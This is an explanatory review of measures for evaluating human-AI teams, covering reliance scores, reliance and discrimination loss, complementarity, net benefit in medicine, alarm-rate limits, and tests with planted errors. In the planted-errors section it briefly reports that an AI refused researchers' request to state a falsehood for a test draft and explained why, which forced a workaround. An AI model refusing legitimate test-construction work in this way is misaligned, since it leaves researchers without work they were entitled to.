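Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, compared 32 performance measures by two standards. A measure should be "proper", meaning that on average no wrong set of probabilities can score better than the correct ones. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or correctly account for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that met neither standard. They also point out that choosing a threshold by the Youden index implicitly sets it at the base rate. If 1%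 of cases are events, this treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a weighting few users of the index would knowingly choose.

Measures of how well a model ranks cases do not show whether its risk estimates are too high or too low. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would not change a common ranking measure, the area under the ROC curve, but doctors who used the new figures would advise even women at extreme risk against advanced surgery.

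### Measures for advice

Reliance on advice is usually measured by overreliance, the share of wrong advice that people follow, and underreliance, the share of correct advice that they reject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 13 reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance. The review found no consensus on how to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately.

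These rates leave out what the person would have decided without the advice. Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions, then sees an AI's answers and may change their own.

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The final answer matches the AI's wrong advice in 16 of 20 cases, so the overreliance rate is 80%. But the advice misled the person in only six of those cases, because in the other ten the person had already chosen the wrong answer.

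*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two newer scores that count only the cases in which exactly one partner was right at first. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, here in 12 of 20 cases (60%). Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong, here in 4 of 10 cases (40%).

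Researchers need to report both scores, because someone who always follows the AI gets 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance. A design that improves one score may worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that described features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Someone who expects advice may put little effort into their first answer, which leaves more mistakes for the AI to correct and could make its advice look more useful than it is.

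An average over correct and wrong advice is also easy to misread, because it depends on how much of the advice is correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, these figures would raise the share of appropriate responses from 62.4% to 65.4% if three-quarters of the advice were correct, but lower it from 47.5% to 46.9% if only a quarter were. The experiment gave no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

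### Following advice too often or in the wrong cases

A person may do badly because they follow a machine too often, or because they follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two problems. It defines reliance as how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree, because there is no choice to make when they agree.

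Researchers can compare a person working with an AI to an ideal decision-maker who knows, from the information available in each case, whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. They can also calculate how well this ideal decision-maker would do if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. The resulting drop in performance is the "reliance loss". Any further shortfall in the person's performance is the "discrimination loss", which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

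For example, suppose a person and an AI disagree on 200 yes-or-no questions. In 120 of them the evidence favours the AI, which is right 80% of the time. In the other 80 it favours the person, and the AI is right only 30% of the time. The table gives losses as numbers of correct answers.

| How the person decides | Follows the AI | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
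| Ideally | 120 times | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the AI | 200 times | 120 | 32 | 0 |
| Follows the AI in cases chosen at random | 120 times | 104 | 0 | 48 |
| Follows it in 112 of the 120 cases that favour it and 48 of the 80 that don't | 160 times | 128 | 16 | 8 |

The person who always follows the AI needs to learn that it is often wrong, but a general warning about its errors wouldn't help the person who follows it at random, because they already follow it the right number of times. They need help recognising which cases it gets wrong. Guo and colleagues also express each loss as a share of what an ideal choice would add to the better partner's score, which is 32 answers here. This shows how serious a loss is. In a simple count, following bad advice in a close case weighs the same as following it when the person's own answer was much more likely to be right.

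Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered questions from the American law school admission test with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

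In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even combining their answers with the AI's in the best possible way would have added little. So the team's failure to beat the AI in that experiment is weak evidence that people use advice badly.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how researchers estimate ideal performance. For their main results, Guo and colleagues estimated it from the same cases they used to score people, almost as if the ideal decision-maker knew how each case had turned out. This overstates what anyone could achieve, but they report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

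### Measures for the division of tasks

A simple measure of misallocation is the share of cases in which the partner assigned the case was wrong and the other would have been right. In the picture-labelling experiment by Fügener and colleagues, this happened with about 16% of pictures when people chose which to hand over to the AI, and with about 3% when the AI's confidence determined who labelled each one.

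To calculate this share, researchers need both partners' answers to every case. Workplaces rarely have them, because work is divided so that only one partner does each case. A hospital could estimate the share by giving a random sample of cases to both.

The measure also counts a sound allocation as an error when the chosen partner happens to be wrong and the other right. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time on some kind of case and the machine 60%, with independent errors. Sending these cases to the person is correct, but in 6% of them the person will be wrong and the machine right. A fairer score would compare each partner's chance of being right when the case was assigned.

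A manager could also reduce the share to zero by choosing two partners who make exactly the same mistakes. No case would then go to the wrong partner, but the team would gain nothing from having two. A report therefore needs to give the share alongside the team's accuracy and the best accuracy that any division of the cases could have reached.

### Comparing the team with each partner

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property of a team. A team qualifies whether it beats its better partner by a tenth of a point or by ten points. The definition also leaves out the cost of the extra partner's time.

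The result depends on how researchers measure each partner working alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed ChatBench, the experiment Kong and colleagues used to test their model of redundant evidence.

| | Accuracy alone, Kong and colleagues | Accuracy alone, Riedl and Weidmann |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7% | 39% |

Kong and colleagues found that GPT-4o alone did slightly better than people using it, but Riedl and Weidmann found that the people did better. The two analyses probably differed in how the models received the questions or in which questions were included. If Riedl and Weidmann's lower scores for the models alone understate what the models can do in a conversation, some of the gain they attribute to collaboration came from the models.

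A team's advantage may also depend on which questions the researchers chose. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the data from Bansal and colleagues, treating the questions as a sample from a larger set. The team's advantage over its better partner remained on two tasks that involved judging the sentiment of texts, but not on the law school questions. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. A team like this might therefore lose its advantage on a set of questions that the AI gets wrong more often.

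Teams can also be equally accurate but make a different mix of errors. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no AI, some got recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, but people with recommendations needed less evidence to report a theme.

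Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias". Whether the shift did harm depends on how serious each kind of error is. People without AI were very cautious about reporting themes, and recommendations made people somewhat less cautious, which could be an improvement if missing a theme is as bad as reporting a false one. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but their participants were lay people who differed in how much they knew about the task.

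It is also useful to compare a team with other ways of combining people and AI, not only with each partner working alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a person and an AI decide independently and a second person breaks any tie. If each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, this procedure is right 82.6% of the time and needs the second person in 38% of cases. A team in which one person takes the AI's advice could do better than either partner alone and still do worse than this procedure, though it would use less staff time.

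### Weighing errors by their cost

Of the two alarm systems described earlier, A catches 15 more events than B but gives 792 more false alarms. If staff act on every alarm, A is better only if a miss does more harm than about 53 false alarms (792 divided by 15).

But staff may respond to the systems differently. More than 90% of A's alarms are false, compared with 71% of B's. Suppose that staff act on 70% of A's alarms and 95% of B's, and that they are as likely to ignore a true alarm as a false one.

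| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Events caught | 66.5 | 76 |
| False alarms acted on | 693 | 188 |

B now catches more events with fewer false alarms, so it is better however much harm a miss does. Staff would have to act on 80% of A's alarms for A to catch as many events as B. Even if they acted on 90%, A would be worth choosing only if one miss did more harm than about 74 false alarms.

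This reversal depends on staff ignoring alarms at random. If they can often recognise false ones, they might act on 90% of A's true alarms and 68% of its false ones, which still averages about 70%. A would then catch 85.5 events and be better than B if a miss did more harm than about 51 false alarms. An evaluation should therefore record responses to true and false alarms separately.

The response rates in this example are invented. The evidence doesn't support assuming that more false alarms always make people respond less. False alarms delayed responses in the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, but not among the American air traffic controllers. A buyer would have to measure how the actual staff respond, preferably over months.

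### Net benefit in medicine

Medical researchers often weigh errors with a measure called net benefit. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, calculate it from the number of patients (n) and a threshold probability (pt), the lowest risk of disease at which a patient would accept the treatment or test:

Net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × pt / (1 − pt)

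The threshold reflects how bad one error is considered relative to the other. A man who would have a prostate biopsy at a cancer risk of 20% or more, but not at a lower risk, treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 50% would mean that he considered the two equally bad.

Vickers and colleagues applied the measure to 740 men whose doctors had recommended a biopsy, 192 of whom had cancer. A model used blood tests, age and a physical examination to predict which men had it. At a threshold of 25%, the model's net benefit was about 0.117, compared with 0.013 for biopsying every man. The difference is equivalent to finding about ten more cancers per 100 men with no more unnecessary biopsies.

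The same formula shows when each of the two alarm systems is worth using, if staff act on every alarm.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than about 2.5 | Ignore both systems |
| About 2.5 to 53 | System B |
| About 53 to 1,782 | System A |
| More than about 1,782 | Treat every case as an event |

A designer can't improve net benefit by exaggerating risks. According to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, any difference between the predicted and true probabilities lowers net benefit. A designer can still choose a threshold that makes their model look good. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* makes this harder by fixing the range of thresholds in advance, from 5% to 30%. A 5% threshold treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral,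 and a 30% threshold treats it as about 2.3 times as bad.

Researchers normally calculate net benefit as if doctors followed the model in every case. To judge a team, they would have to use the doctors' actual decisions, as in the example where staff ignored some of the alarms.

### Limits on alarm rates in industry

Control rooms in chemical plants and refineries commonly use a simpler scheme that limits how many alarms each operator receives. ISA-18.2, an alarm management standard from the International Society of Automation, treats an average of about six alarms an hour per operator as very likely acceptable and about twelve as the maximum manageable.

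If the 10,000 cases in the example arrived evenly over one week, A would give about 6.5 alarms an hour, slightly above the lower limit, and B about 1.7. If they arrived evenly over a month, both systems would be well within the limit. Whether a system exceeds the limit therefore depends on how fast the work arrives, which net benefit doesn't account for.

A rate limit is easy to check from the alarm log. But it doesn't count misses, so a plant could meet it by switching off useful alarms. The FAA's blocking at Guam would have easily met such a limit. A limit also counts six true alarms an hour the same as six false ones, so it is a poor guide to the value of each alarm. It works best as a restriction on designs that already meet a separate standard for misses.

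### Who sets the weights and who bears the costs

Experts can disagree widely about how much each kind of error matters. Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40% for the ovarian tumour model. At 5%, a doctor accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated properly, compared with up to 1.5 at 40%. The weights may also vary with the patient's characteristics and preferences and with the health system.

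Such disagreement doesn't always prevent a decision. Someone who thinks a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm and someone who thinks it is 50 times as bad should both choose System B. Evaluators can therefore avoid some arguments by first calculating the ratio at which the choice changes.

A patient deciding about surgery can apply their own threshold, but a ward alarm or a pedestrian detector has one setting for everyone. Someone has to choose that setting on other people's behalf, and may suffer few of the consequences. In Tempe, needless braking would have bothered people in the car and drivers behind it, while a pedestrian died when the car didn't brake. An engineer whose test riders complain about sudden stops is reminded of needless braking every day, but almost never of failures to brake.

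Adding up the harm from errors also hides how it is distributed. Suppose one group of patients made up half of the cases and had half of the events. If all 20 of System B's misses fell on that group, the system would miss 40% of that group's events and none of the other group's, but the total harm would be the same as if the misses were evenly spread. Reporting errors separately for each group would reveal this difference, but how much extra total harm to accept to make the errors more even is a moral and political question.

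The comparison should also include time. If every alarm takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes staff about 36 hours for A and about 9 for B, or about 1.8 extra hours for each of the 15 additional events that A catches. That is worthwhile if the event is a cardiac arrest and probably not if it is a scratched product. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took an average of 48.5 seconds, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got only a recommendation. Over 1,000 cases, that difference would add more than five hours.

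A check that takes a minute may be harmless on a quiet night but delay urgent treatment on a busy one. Workload is harder to measure than time. Researchers often ask people to rate it, for instance with NASA's Task Load Index, but Damacharla and colleagues warn that personality affects such ratings. They say they excluded cognitive load from their ten measures because it lacks an objective measure, yet they include "mental computation" and support it with studies of cognitive load. A practical alternative is to record which tasks people delay or skip when alarms increase, such as medication rounds.

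### Tests with planted errors

Errors in ordinary work are often rare, and those that everyone missed may never be known. Testers can solve both problems by planting errors and checking whether people find them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for people who work with an AI assistant. In one format, software inserts mistakes into the AI's draft, such as a claim that the source material doesn't support, and the candidate has to correct the draft.

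The researchers first tried telling the AI to state a falsehood, but it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the planted error. So they insert mistakes after the AI has replied.

The test counts each corrected error as a hit and each correct statement changed as a false alarm. Both counts matter because a candidate who distrusts everything will find every error but also change correct statements. The table shows invented results for a draft with four planted errors and 16 correct statements.

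| Candidate | Errors corrected | Correct statements changed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 of 4 | 1 of 16 | 1.88 |
| Suspicious | 4 of 4 | 8 of 16 | 1.28 |
| Changes everything | 4 of 4 | 16 of 16 | −0.61 |
| Changes nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 16 | 0.61 |

A test that counted only corrected errors would rank the suspicious candidate above the careful one, although the suspicious candidate spoiled half of the correct material. Peh and colleagues recommend including true statements that look surprising, so that candidates have to check them instead of changing whatever seems odd. To pass, a candidate must both catch the errors and leave correct content alone. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands did not include the second requirement.

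The last two rows of the table show a problem with short tests. Someone who changes everything or nothing has shown no ability to tell errors from correct statements, so their d′ should be zero. Because d′ is infinite when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, Peh and colleagues use the standard correction of adding half a case to each count. With only four errors, that half case has a large effect and moves the scores away from zero. They recommend estimating d′ across several drafts.

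Peh and colleagues record how long candidates take but leave it out of the score. Someone who sends the AI's draft unread will always be fastest, so rewarding speed would discourage checking. They also don't let good work make up for the most serious failures. For example, a candidate who leaks private information can't reach even the basic level on that task. Under net benefit, however, enough correct decisions can outweigh any error with a finite penalty.

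If candidates can use an AI to look for the errors, the test may measure the AI instead of the person. In one study, a model given a flawed draft and its source corrected every error in all 15 runs. The study therefore estimates how often someone could pass by copying the AI's output. If copying works half the time, a task of average difficulty for the candidate provides only a third of the information it otherwise would, so the test needs three times as many tasks. Five failed attempts out of five show only that the true success rate of copying is probably below 45%.

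The evidence for this test comes entirely from simulated candidates, and its developers plan to sell it. In one trial, only one of 155 simulated candidates who copied passed. This suggests that copying seldom works, but not that the test predicts how well real people do their jobs. Riedl and Weidmann's analysis gives some reason to test people with an AI rather than alone, because the people who did best alone were likely, but not certain, to do best with an AI.

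Planted errors are also usually much more common than real ones. In the example, one statement in five is wrong. If one in 100 were wrong at work, and the consequences of each decision were the same, a candidate would need evidence about 25 times as strong before changing a statement, according to the formula for the best threshold. A candidate whose threshold was ideal for the test would therefore change too many correct statements at work unless they adjusted it. Employers could instead plant errors in everyday work at close to the natural rate, and remove any that staff miss before they do harm. Collecting enough cases would take many months, and staff who knew about the practice might check more carefully than usual.
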